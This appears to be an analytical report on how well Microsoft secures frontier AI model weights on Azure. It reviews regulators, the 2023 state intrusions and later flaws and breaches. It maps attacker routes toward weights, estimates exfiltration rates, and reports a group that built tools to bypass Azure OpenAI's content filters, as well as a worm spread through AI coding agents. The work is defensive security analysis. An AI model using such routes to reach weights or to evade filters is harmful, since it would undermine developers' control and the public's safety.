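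Since 2025, Google DeepMind has matched RAND's security levels to particular AI abilities. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Google asks for less protection than Microsoft does for a dangerous cyber model, but unlike Microsoft it specifies a level designed to withstand attacks by states. Neither Google's recommendations nor Microsoft's likely measures show what protection either company has in place today.

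### Who can check?

Several bodies have some authority over these promises. The table shows what each can learn and what it can force Microsoft to do.

| Who checks | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal audit and board | Potentially everything | Whatever management or the board decides |
| European Commission | Documents, information and the model itself, on request | Changes to a model or its withdrawal from the EU market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
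| California | The published framework and reports of certain incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US and UK government testers | Models that Microsoft chooses to share | Nothing |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors | The controls within the scope of the audit | Nothing, though they can withhold a clean report or a certificate |
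| White House accord | Nothing at Microsoft, which is not among the reported signatories | Nothing |

Microsoft's executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release a High or Critical model, based on documents that company staff prepare. Internal audit and the board oversee the framework, and employees can report concerns anonymously. Outside experts take part in evaluations, but Microsoft's internal experts decide when to involve them. Microsoft also promises to publish each model's risk classification, which would show outsiders whether a model was rated High or Critical, but not whether its weights had the promised protection.

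Of the outside bodies, the European Commission has the most power. The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the provider. Based on Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, the largest possible fine would be about $8.5 billion.

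Microsoft has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. A developer of a frontier model should clearly expect attacks by states, but the wording could be read to exclude them. The chapter also lists measures for protecting weights, such as keeping a register of every place that holds them, and calls for developers to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, to the Commission within five days of discovering it.

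The chapter's security rules exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one already available for free. On independent benchmarks, Microsoft's earlier MAI models had scored about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, so some of them may be exempt.

For OpenAI's models, the EU's duty falls on OpenAI as the provider, even when Microsoft owns the physical infrastructure. The Commission could ask OpenAI how Azure protects Astra, and OpenAI would have to get the answer from Microsoft. Microsoft would become a provider if it modified the model heavily enough, and the Commission's guideline for that is also a third of the original computation. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers cloud companies as hosts and requires them to manage risks and report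 significant incidents, but it has no rules specific to model weights.

California's law is weaker, but it is more useful than its small penalties suggest. A large developer of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if the developer doesn't follow it. If Microsoft trains such a model and rates it High, failing to encrypt the weights could be a breach of the law. This gives some legal force to the firm commitments in Microsoft's framework, but does little for its section on Critical models, which contains hardly any. Developers must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a government that stole a model and used it for espionage might never trigger a report.

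New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Microsoft's framework cites the California and New York laws but not Illinois's frontier AI law.

ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and with Britain's AISI. The AISI agreement covers ways of evaluating dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes similar work with institutes in Australia and Singapore, and a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. These testers could find out whether a model deserves a Critical rating. To check how well its weights are protected, they would need to inspect Microsoft's data centres and access records, and nothing in the published descriptions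 suggests that they do.

Ordinary certificates do involve checking security controls. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against a set of criteria and, in the fuller version, tests samples over several months. An auditor might confirm that managers approved every new account in the sample. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a working system for managing information security. But neither standard specifies how capable an attacker the controls must stop, and a company can pass without testing whether a skilled team could steal a particular file. Microsoft's cloud services already had both a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification when state attackers broke into them in 2023.

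In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that technology companies had signed a White House accord under which they would police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The reported signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft is not among them, but its absence matters less than it may appear to because the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor at OpenAI might ask about the copies of OpenAI's models on Azure, but whether it got an answer would depend on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

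OpenAI is probably in the best position to check Azure. It knows what its weights are worth and has the technical staff to judge how Microsoft protects them. It can also move work to other clouds if it doesn't like what it finds. Large customers often negotiate a right to audit their suppliers, and OpenAI may well have one, although the published terms don't mention it. Even if OpenAI inspects Azure, it has commercial reasons to keep the results private, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

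## How did state attackers get into Microsoft in 2023, and would those routes have led to weights?

Two state groups broke into Microsoft in 2023. Storm-0558, a Chinese group, forged log-in tokens with a stolen Microsoft key and read the email of senior US officials. Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password of an old test account and used it to get into the email of Microsoft executives. Azure had been offering GPT-4 since March 2023, so a frontier model's weights were on Microsoft's machines during both intrusions. There is no public report that either group reached the weights.

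### A key that should have expired

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, a login system issues a token that proves who they are, signed with a signing key. Anyone who has the key can make valid tokens for the accounts it covers, without a password or a second factor. Microsoft used separate keys for business accounts and for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016.

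The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's expert panel on major cyber incidents, investigated the break-in. According to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. Microsoft replaced business keys automatically but consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for old keys that still worked.

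According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a consumer key worked on business email because the mail system didn't check that the key was the right kind for the account. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the details of consumer and business keys at one shared address, so that an application could work with both kinds of account. The application then had to check both the token's signature and the kind of key. Microsoft's software library checked only the signature, but the mail system's developers assumed that it did both checks when they switched to the shared address in 2022. The Board concluded that Storm-0558 could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

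The group used this access selectively, reading mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

State Department analysts noticed the intrusion in mid-June 2023, before Microsoft did. The department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual entries. Few, if any, of the other victims had that log. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and took ten days to discover that they had forged authentication tokens.

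### How did the key get out?

Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that an attacker broke the encryption with a quantum computer.

In September 2023 Microsoft published the explanation it thought most probable. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, leaving a snapshot of its memory (a crash dump) that contained the key by mistake. Staff had moved the dump to a debugging system on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 found it through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board that November but didn't correct the public post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Its leading hypothesis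 is still that the key left the secure environment through some operational error, and that the group got it through the engineer's account.

The evidence about the engineer is better. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on 5G, and gave one of its engineers a corporate log-in. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. At some point between April and August 2021, the group used a captured token to sign in to Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. It looked for documents about managing Azure and about identity systems.

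Microsoft links this intrusion to the stolen key mainly because it knows of no other time that Storm-0558 was in its network, and it no longer had logs that could confirm the link. The Board therefore left open whether the group had also taken other keys or sensitive data. This may be the most worrying part of the episode for anyone whose secrets Microsoft keeps. Without knowing how the group got in, Microsoft also can't be sure that it has closed the route.

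### What the Review Board concluded

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". If Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys, or had set an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. If the mail system had checked the type of key, the group could not have read government or company mail with it.

The Board also found that other large clouds had defences Microsoft lacked. Google relied as much as possible on tokens it recorded in a database when it issued them, so it could reject any it hadn't issued. Amazon's cloud used narrow keys that each authorised one action, and Oracle's gave each customer its own key pair. Microsoft had a single key that could sign tokens for all consumers and, because of the flaw, for business customers too. The Board learned about these defences mostly from interviews with the companies, so the comparison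 shows that better designs were practical but doesn't prove that the other clouds were safer overall.

The Board's broadest finding was that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It based this partly on Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys, its failure to detect the engineer's compromised laptop, and its delay of months in correcting a wrong public explanation. It also cited the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, which the Board had not investigated. It suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

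These findings deserve a lot of weight, because the Board spoke to 20 organisations and Microsoft cooperated fully. But they concern identity systems and management, and the Board did not examine how Microsoft protected AI models.

### How Midnight Blizzard got from a test account to source code

Midnight Blizzard's attack began in late November 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group tried a few likely passwords on a limited number of accounts, using home internet connections to make the attempts look like ordinary users' traffic. One password worked, on an account in an old test tenant that didn't use multi-factor log-in.

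In that tenant the group found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones access to mailboxes. Then it read the mail of senior leaders and of staff in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. At first it looked for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

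Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. The company removed the group from the email accounts on or about the next day, according to its first notice to investors, *Item 1.05. Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024).

The stolen mail contained various secrets, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft, and Midnight Blizzard started trying to use them. Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 8 March that the group had used stolen information to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems, and that some of the group's attacks, such as password guessing, had grown as much as tenfold in February. In an updated notice to investors the same day, *Form 8-K/A* (2024), Microsoft warned that "further unauthorized access may occur". In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft still told investors that the group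 could keep using what it had stolen to attempt access.

### Would these routes have led to weights?

The table shows what the attackers could have done next from each foothold if they had wanted model weights. Microsoft or the Board has documented everything in the second column. The third column is inference, because Microsoft hasn't described how it stored weights at the time. The fourth lists the barriers that should have stopped the attackers. Whether those barriers covered weights in 2023 is also inference unless noted.

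| Foothold | What the attackers did or could do (documented) | What it might have opened on the way to weights (inference) | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558: an engineer's corporate account, 2021 | Read documents on Azure management and identity | Model files, or keys to them, left in corporate or debugging systems | Separation of the corporate network from production |
| Storm-0558: the signing key and the validation flaw, 2023 | Read business email; the key could also have opened some other cloud applications | Storage for weights, if it had a similar flaw | A check on the type of key; storage that the internet can't reach |
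| Midnight Blizzard: a password for a test account | Signed in to an old test tenant | A forgotten copy of a model in that tenant | Multi-factor log-in, which this account lacked; a register of all copies |
| Midnight Blizzard: the over-privileged application | Created applications and gave them access to corporate mail | Permission to read storage in the corporate tenant | Weights in a separate tenant; approval by several people |
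| Midnight Blizzard: executives' and security staff's mail | Found secrets and tried to use them | A password or key for a system that holds weights | Secrets that expire quickly; keys that never leave hardware |
| Midnight Blizzard: source code and internal systems | Got into some of each | Details of how Microsoft's servers load weights, or a chance to alter that software | Code review; checks on the build process; separation from production |

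Storm-0558's key gave it the widest reach. The Board found that the key could also have opened Microsoft and third-party applications that accepted consumer accounts or failed to check tokens properly, but did not name them. To read weights with a forged token, the group would have needed to reach, from outside, a storage system that accepted the wrong kind of key, and to impersonate an account with permission to read the file. Encryption of the stored file would not then have stopped it. There is no public evidence that Azure's storage accepted the wrong kind of key, but Microsoft didn't know that its mail system did until the group had used the flaw.

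The over-privileged application looks like the most direct path to weights, because the attackers used it to grant permissions. Azure lets a tenant's top administrator take control of every subscription in the tenant, including its storage accounts. If the application could have granted that role, Midnight Blizzard might have reached any weights in the corporate tenant. Microsoft has disclosed that the attackers used the application to grant access to mailboxes, but not what else it could grant.

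The main barrier in either case would have been the separation between Microsoft's corporate network, where people read email and browse the web, and its production environment. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that employees needed dedicated accounts, locked-down computers and hardware log-in devices to enter production, and received permissions only when they needed them. Neither group is known to have signed in to production as an employee, which counts in Microsoft's favour. The same separation would protect weights kept in production, but researchers' copies and checkpoints may have been kept elsewhere.

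Both breaches also involved links between environments that Microsoft meant to keep separate. The test application connected an abandoned tenant to the corporate one. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, the signing key was moved from production to the corporate network during ordinary work. The same could happen to weights, because a crash dump, which is a snapshot of a server's memory after a crash, might contain part of the model or the key to the encrypted weights file. Microsoft now forbids staff to take crash dumps out of production, and its newer hardware keeps keys out of the server's memory.

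Weights are much harder to copy out than a key or a batch of emails because the files are so large. If the 60,000 State Department emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they totaled about 6 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model is about 170 times larger. But both groups had plenty of time. Over six uninterrupted weeks, an attacker could take out a terabyte at an average of only 2.2 megabits per second, which is slower than most home connections. To catch the theft, Microsoft would have had to notice a modest, steady flow of data, and in 2023 it failed to notice a foreign group reading government email until the State Department reported it.

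### What does the lack of reports show?

The evidence that Storm-0558 didn't use its forged tokens against weights is fairly good. Microsoft's own systems no longer used the 2016 key, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery, and investigators could search the logs for those tokens. After extensive log analysis, Microsoft told the Board it was confident that the group had used the key only against Exchange Online. But the Board also heard that the intrusion may have started before 15 May, the date Microsoft published, because Microsoft normally kept such logs for only 30 days. Logs from the 2021 intrusion are missing, so the lack of evidence there shows very little.

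Microsoft's only public statement about AI systems in connection with Midnight Blizzard came on 19 January 2024, when it reported no evidence that the group had any access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems" (Microsoft, 2024). Seven weeks later, the company disclosed that the group had accessed source code. The January statement may have been accurate at the time, since the group could have used the stolen secrets afterwards.

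Microsoft last gave an explicit reassurance about its AI systems a week after it discovered the intrusion. In March, it reported no evidence of a compromise only for "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems" and did not mention AI. That category would not have included a training cluster or an archive of checkpoints, though it presumably included the machines that served GPT-4 to customers. The omission isn't evidence that the group reached AI systems, since Microsoft may have had nothing new to report.

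Neither group is known to have looked for weights. Storm-0558 wanted diplomatic email shortly before the US Secretary of State visited Beijing, and Midnight Blizzard wanted to know what Microsoft knew about the group. So these breaches did not test the barriers around weights against someone trying to get past them.

The lack of any reported theft is also weaker evidence against espionage than against crime. Criminals often reveal a theft by selling the data or demanding a ransom, while a spy agency would run a stolen model quietly. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 5% chance that one of these groups copied a model's weights, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. Hearing nothing should then lower the chance of theft from 5% to about 3.6%. Microsoft warns investors that intruders may spread undetected from a foothold, and that it may be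 unable to give "prompt, full, and reliable information" about an incident.

The State Department caught Storm-0558 by monitoring its own record of who had opened its mail, independently of Microsoft. OpenAI could monitor access to its weights in the same way if Microsoft gave it a log of every time a person or program read the files. Microsoft's own MAI models have no outside owner to do this.

### Who would investigate a theft of weights?

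The Cyber Safety Review Board would have been an obvious choice. For the Microsoft review, it had eight federal officials, from bodies including the NSA, the FBI and the Defense Department, and four members from outside government. It published its findings, and its questions led Microsoft to correct its crash-dump explanation.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Board's. This stopped the Board's review of Salt Typhoon's break-ins at US telephone companies before the members had published any findings. Unless the department has since appointed new members, the United States has no standing panel that investigates major breaches and tells the public what went wrong.

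Several other organisations could still investigate:

- **The FBI** has the strongest powers in the United States. After the State Department's discovery in 2023, the government used legal process to get a copy of a server that Storm-0558 had rented, and the FBI analysed it. Its aim is to identify attackers and build cases, so it may never publish how they got in.
- **CISA**, the US cybersecurity agency, helped the State Department investigate. It depended on Microsoft for much of its information, and Microsoft held off contacting it until it could confirm more details.
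- **The NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre** also helped victims in 2023. They may know from their own intelligence that a government has stolen a model, but they would often have reasons to keep that secret.
- **The Securities and Exchange Commission** requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, which is why Microsoft filed its notices about Midnight Blizzard. It could examine whether a disclosure was late or misleading. A theft of OpenAI's weights from Azure might not count as material to a company as large as Microsoft.
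- **The European Commission** could use its powers under the AI Act, but for OpenAI's models on Azure it would have to go through OpenAI.

If someone stole OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights from Azure, the lab could also hire investigators, who would need Microsoft's logs and its permission to examine the machines. The Board had no power to force Microsoft to answer either, and relied on its cooperation.

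The quality of any investigation would depend on the records. After failing to find out how Storm-0558 got the key, the Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years longer. It also recommended that they consider keeping the most valuable kinds of logs for ten years. Applied to model weights, the same rule would mean logging every access and keeping the logs while the model is in service and for at least two years after that.

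## What has gone wrong at Microsoft since the reform began, and has any of it touched AI assets?

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023. No company, researcher or reporter investigating Microsoft's main security failures since then has reported a theft of model weights. But attackers have used stolen keys to resell access to OpenAI's models, and they probably got malicious code into repositories that Microsoft publishes for AI developers. Microsoft has also had to fix severe flaws in the services that run the models.

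A failure in Microsoft's own cloud, where the weights are stored, matters much more for keeping them secure than a failure in software that customers install on their own machines.

| Failure | Where it happened | How long it lasted | Who found it | SFI goal it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint attacks, July 2025 | Customers' own servers | Two weeks from the first known attack to the second patch | Outside researchers disclosed the flaws | Fixing flaws quickly |
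| "Actor token" flaw, July 2025 | Microsoft's cloud | Unknown | Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher | Keeping tenants apart |
| Engineers in China, reported July 2025 | Microsoft's clouds for the US government | About ten years | Reporters at ProPublica | Giving staff only the access they need |
| GitHub repositories, May to June 2026 | Microsoft's public code | 17 days from the first known compromise to the shutdown | Outside security companies | Protecting source code and secrets |
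| Entra Connect Health, July to November 2026 | Microsoft's cloud | 119 days | Microsoft | Detecting intrusions |

### SharePoint and other software that customers run

In July 2025, attackers broke into many servers that customers were using to run SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes two flaws used together. One let an attacker pose as a legitimate user, and the other let the attacker run programs on the server. Neither affected the online version of SharePoint, which Microsoft runs itself.

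Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, for the attacks, along with a third China-based group that it calls Storm-2603, which began spreading ransomware on 18 July. The attacks began by 7 July, one day before Microsoft's first patch, according to ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom. The attackers soon found a way round that patch, so Microsoft released a second one on 21 July (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

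The attackers also copied the servers' *machine keys*, which a server uses to mark data as genuine. Anyone with these keys can forge data that the server will trust, so installing the patch was not enough to shut the attackers out. Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well. Storm-0558 had used a stolen Microsoft key in a similar way in 2023.

An intruder on a customer's SharePoint server isn't inside Azure, so these attacks gave nobody a path to the weights stored there. The attacks could matter indirectly if a compromised server belonged to an AI developer and held documents about the developer's defences. Linen Typhoon, which has focused on stealing intellectual property since 2012, would have had good reason to read such documents.

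Outlook had a similar customer-side flaw in November 2026. Opening a specially made message file made Outlook send an attacker a code derived from the user's Windows password, according to Infobae's *Microsoft admitió que atacantes accedieron a correos de administradores de empresas* (2026). Attackers were already using the flaw when Microsoft fixed it. A flaw like this could help someone take over an employee's account at an AI developer, but the attacker would still need to get from that account to the weights.

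### Flaws in Microsoft's log-in system

In July 2025 Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, that could have given an attacker administrator rights in any organisation's tenant (*One Token to rule them all*, Mollema, 2025). The flaw involved *actor tokens*, which come from an old Microsoft service that SharePoint applications and some of Microsoft's internal systems used for authentication.

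An attack would have gone roughly like this:

1. The attacker obtains an actor token in a tenant of their own.
2. The attacker uses it to create an unsigned token for a user in the target's tenant. This requires the target's tenant ID, which is public, and the user's internal identifier, which an attacker could guess.
3. Microsoft's system accepts the token without checking properly that it belongs to the right tenant.
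4. By choosing an administrator as the user, the attacker takes control of the tenant.

Mollema confirmed that he could read data in other test tenants he had access to. Petri's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID Flaw Exposed Global Tenants to Cross-Tenant Attacks* reports that the tokens could not be revoked before they expired. Microsoft closed the flaw the same month. It later raised the severity score to the maximum of 10, according to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability re-scored*.

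The Entra ID flaw is probably the closest any publicly known flaw has come to frontier weights on Azure. heise online's *Entra ID vulnerability* reports that it affected every tenant, which would include those of AI developers that rent Azure. An attacker with administrator rights could have granted an account permission to read the tenant's storage, but would still have had to get past any network restrictions on the storage and any hardware conditions on releasing the decryption key. An administrator can change many such settings, but doing so makes detection more likely.

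Microsoft found no abuse of the flaw in its internal records, and Mollema published a search that customers could run on their own logs. But the records may not cover the whole time the flaw existed. Microsoft normally kept the logs relevant to the Storm-0558 investigation for 30 days, and nobody has published how long the actor token flaw existed. Microsoft had promised that a break-in at one tenant wouldn't give access to others. After it had worked on that for 20 months, an outside researcher still found a way around it in an old service. The mistake was also similar to the one that let Storm-0558's forged tokens work in 2023.

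Entra ID had at least three more severe flaws in 2026:

- In June, an authentication flaw let someone without any account gain higher privileges. Its severity score was 10, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-45480* (2026), a summary by a security research company.
- In August, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a flaw, also scored 10, that let an outsider run code on the service.
- In September, a missing permission check let someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-83941* (2026) gives its score as 9.9.

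The scores measure how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage it might do, not how likely an attack is. Microsoft lists all three flaws as unexploited, but it first listed the August flaw as exploited and changed the entry a day later. *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company gave no immediate explanation for the change. Outsiders cannot independently tell which entry was right, though a clerical error is plausible.

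These disclosures don't show that Entra ID became less safe in 2026. Microsoft had fixed the flaws on its own servers, customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft publishes such entries for transparency. A company that searches harder and discloses more will have a longer list of known flaws. Microsoft's own researchers found the August flaw, which is the kind of discovery the reform should produce.

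Attackers did exploit the next flaw, which was in Entra Connect Health, a service that lets administrators monitor the systems that manage their organisation's accounts. A change on 23 July 2026 introduced the flaw, and Microsoft didn't notice until 9 November, 109 days later, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data*. Microsoft fixed it on 19 November and finished its investigation the next day.

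The attackers could read the email addresses of administrators and technical contacts, along with organisations' names, domains, licence levels and synchronisation status. Microsoft said they did not get passwords, valid keys, log-in tokens or information on Azure subscriptions. The attackers could also get an expired certificate for a service that Microsoft had retired in late 2024, because the system was still storing and distributing it. The certificate no longer worked, but it had stayed in place for almost two years even though Microsoft had been removing unused apps and old credentials for years.

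Gerke reports in *Microsoft räumt Datenabfluss ein* that the flaw also allowed changes to some monitoring settings. Microsoft found no unauthorised changes. It has not disclosed how many organisations were affected, who the attackers were or when they started.

None of the exposed data would let an attacker open a weights file. It is mainly useful for phishing, since an attacker who knows an administrator's address and true details of the organisation can write a convincing fake alert. Phishing-resistant log-ins would stop most of those attempts at Microsoft, but each customer has to protect its own administrators. For the security of weights, the delay in finding the flaw is more worrying than the data exposed. Over 109 uninterrupted days, an intruder could copy out a one-terabyte model at an average of 0.85 megabits per second. A service that reads small text records would never normally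 send that much, and systems that hold weights presumably have closer monitoring. Still, Microsoft took more than three months to find this flaw in part of its identity system, the area it has reformed most.

In 2026 Cymulate, a company that sells security testing tools, described a separate weakness in the same service. Someone with a read-only role could use it to gain further privileges through a path that ordinary access reviews don't show. Cymulate benefits commercially from alarming findings, but the problem is relevant to weights because a company can undercount the people who can read a weights file if its audit misses some routes to the file.

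### Engineers in China

The Defense Department requires anyone working with its most sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft needed some of its foreign engineers to maintain the department's cloud, so it paired them with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025, about a decade after it began.

An engineer in China would open a support ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up and join a video call. The engineer sent commands, which the escort entered into the government's systems. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. The contractor's job advertisement required a clearance, offered pay starting at $18 an hour and listed technical skills only as preferred.

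Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system said an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name was malicious, though he thought the foreign engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that an internal process reviewed their requests. A former Microsoft vice president said audit logs could also reveal a problem. There is no public evidence that any of the foreign engineers attacked the systems they maintained.

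Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the Defense Department, and the plan didn't mention foreign engineers, in China or elsewhere. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in the Government Community Cloud, another of its services for public bodies.

Microsoft ended China-based support for the Defense Department's clouds in July 2025, according to Windows Central's *Literally no one seems to know anything about this*. In September the Pentagon barred all its technology suppliers from using staff in China, as Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reported.

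The case matters for weights because a determined state can recruit or pressure insiders. A legal scholar told ProPublica that Chinese citizens would find it hard to refuse a request from their country's security services. RAND wants sensitive actions to require a second person's approval. Microsoft's escorts in effect filled that role, and the case shows that such a rule works only if the second person understands what they are approving. Someone who approves a change to the software that serves GPT-6.2 Astra would need to be able to recognise a line of code that copies weights.

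Microsoft's announcement covered the Defense Department's clouds, not the commercial Azure regions where it sells OpenAI's models. The citizenship rule that led to the escorts doesn't apply in those regions, so engineers abroad presumably worked there without escorts, subject to Microsoft's ordinary controls. Several people had warned Microsoft about the escorts. Unlike a software flaw, this risk came from a decision that managers had made and defended, and Microsoft didn't change it in the first 20 months of SFI.

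### The disabled GitHub repositories

On 5 June 2026, 73 of Microsoft's repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, went offline within 105 seconds. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists them all. Most were for Azure Functions, which runs small programs in the cloud, but some were for AI developers, including sample code for fine-tuning language models, building chat applications on OpenAI's models and running AI agents.

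The trouble had started on 19 May, when someone published three malicious versions of *durabletask*, a Microsoft software package with about 417,000 downloads a month, within 35 minutes. The attacker used secrets stolen from GitHub Actions, which builds and releases software automatically, to upload them directly to PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. The malicious versions had no matching release in Microsoft's repository, so they bypassed whatever review Microsoft applies to its own code. They were removed within hours, and security companies attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

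The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reports that if a developer copied an infected repository and opened it in an AI coding agent, the June malware stole the developer's credentials for GitHub and several clouds, including Azure. It then used them to add itself to every repository the developer could change. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* names Claude Code and Gemini CLI among the tools that triggered it.

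The 105 seconds reported as the time GitHub took to contain the attack is only the time between the first and last repository going offline. Nobody has published how long the malicious code had been there before that. The 73 repositories taken offline may not all have contained malware, since OpenSourceMalware thought the shutdown covered whole groups of repositories by owner.

TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* says that Microsoft seems never to have replaced the secrets stolen in May, so the same attacker used them again in the June compromise. If that is right, Microsoft left the stolen credentials working for 17 days.

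In its statement, Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something. An employee had earlier told developers on a support forum that one important repository was offline because of "an internal management issue". Microsoft later told Expert Insights that it had restored all the repositories after review (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*).

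OpenSourceMalware, which TechRadar cites for its account, was more cautious. It thought the attackers had plausibly kept their access since May, mainly because durabletask was at the centre of both events, but it called the link to the worm circumstantial. The worm spreads through the accounts of developers it infects, so a single infected Microsoft employee with access to many repositories could also have caused the June compromise, even if Microsoft had replaced every secret stolen in May. The attackers may have reused the old secrets, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

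Either explanation would mean that Microsoft failed to meet its goal of protecting code and secrets. SFI's published measures for engineering systems mostly concern what enters Microsoft's production code, but these attackers went after the code that Microsoft gives to others.

The repositories contained no frontier weights, but the worm shows one way an attacker might reach them. An AI researcher is likely to copy sample code and open it in a coding agent, and may be signed in to cloud storage at the time. If a researcher with permission to read weights had run the worm, the attacker would have had a working Azure credential for that person. The main remaining barrier would then have been storage closed to the internet. Phishing-resistant log-ins don't prevent this, because the malware steals the token issued after log-in.

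### Have attackers reached Microsoft's AI systems?

The largest known exposure of files from Microsoft's AI research came before the reform. Wiz, a cloud security company, disclosed in September 2023 that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data. The researchers had posted a link on GitHub for downloading open-source image-recognition models from Azure storage, but the link opened the whole storage account. Anyone with the link could read backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

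The link had been public since 2020 when Wiz found it in June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz reported it. Wiz didn't report any frontier weights among the files, and Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed. But the files totaled 38 terabytes, as much as 38 one-terabyte models, and somebody could have copied them all in about three and a half days at one gigabit per second. The link also allowed changes to the files, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models that other people were downloading.

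This was a researcher's copy outside the well-guarded production systems, the kind that an inventory of weights is most likely to miss. The researchers had published the access themselves, so nobody had broken any encryption or stolen a password. Microsoft later removed public access from storage and other resources, which directly addresses this problem.

The Storm-2139 case involved OpenAI's models, but not their weights. Microsoft found the abuse in mid-2024 and sued in December, accusing the Storm-2139 group of using stolen customer keys to get into Azure OpenAI, the service that runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers. The group built tools to get round the filters and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft got a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 it named four of the developers, who were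 in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

According to Microsoft, Storm-2139 collected keys that customers had left publicly exposed, so the case is stronger evidence about customers' habits than about Azure's defences. Microsoft could cancel the keys, trace the users and take the group to court because the models stayed on its own servers.

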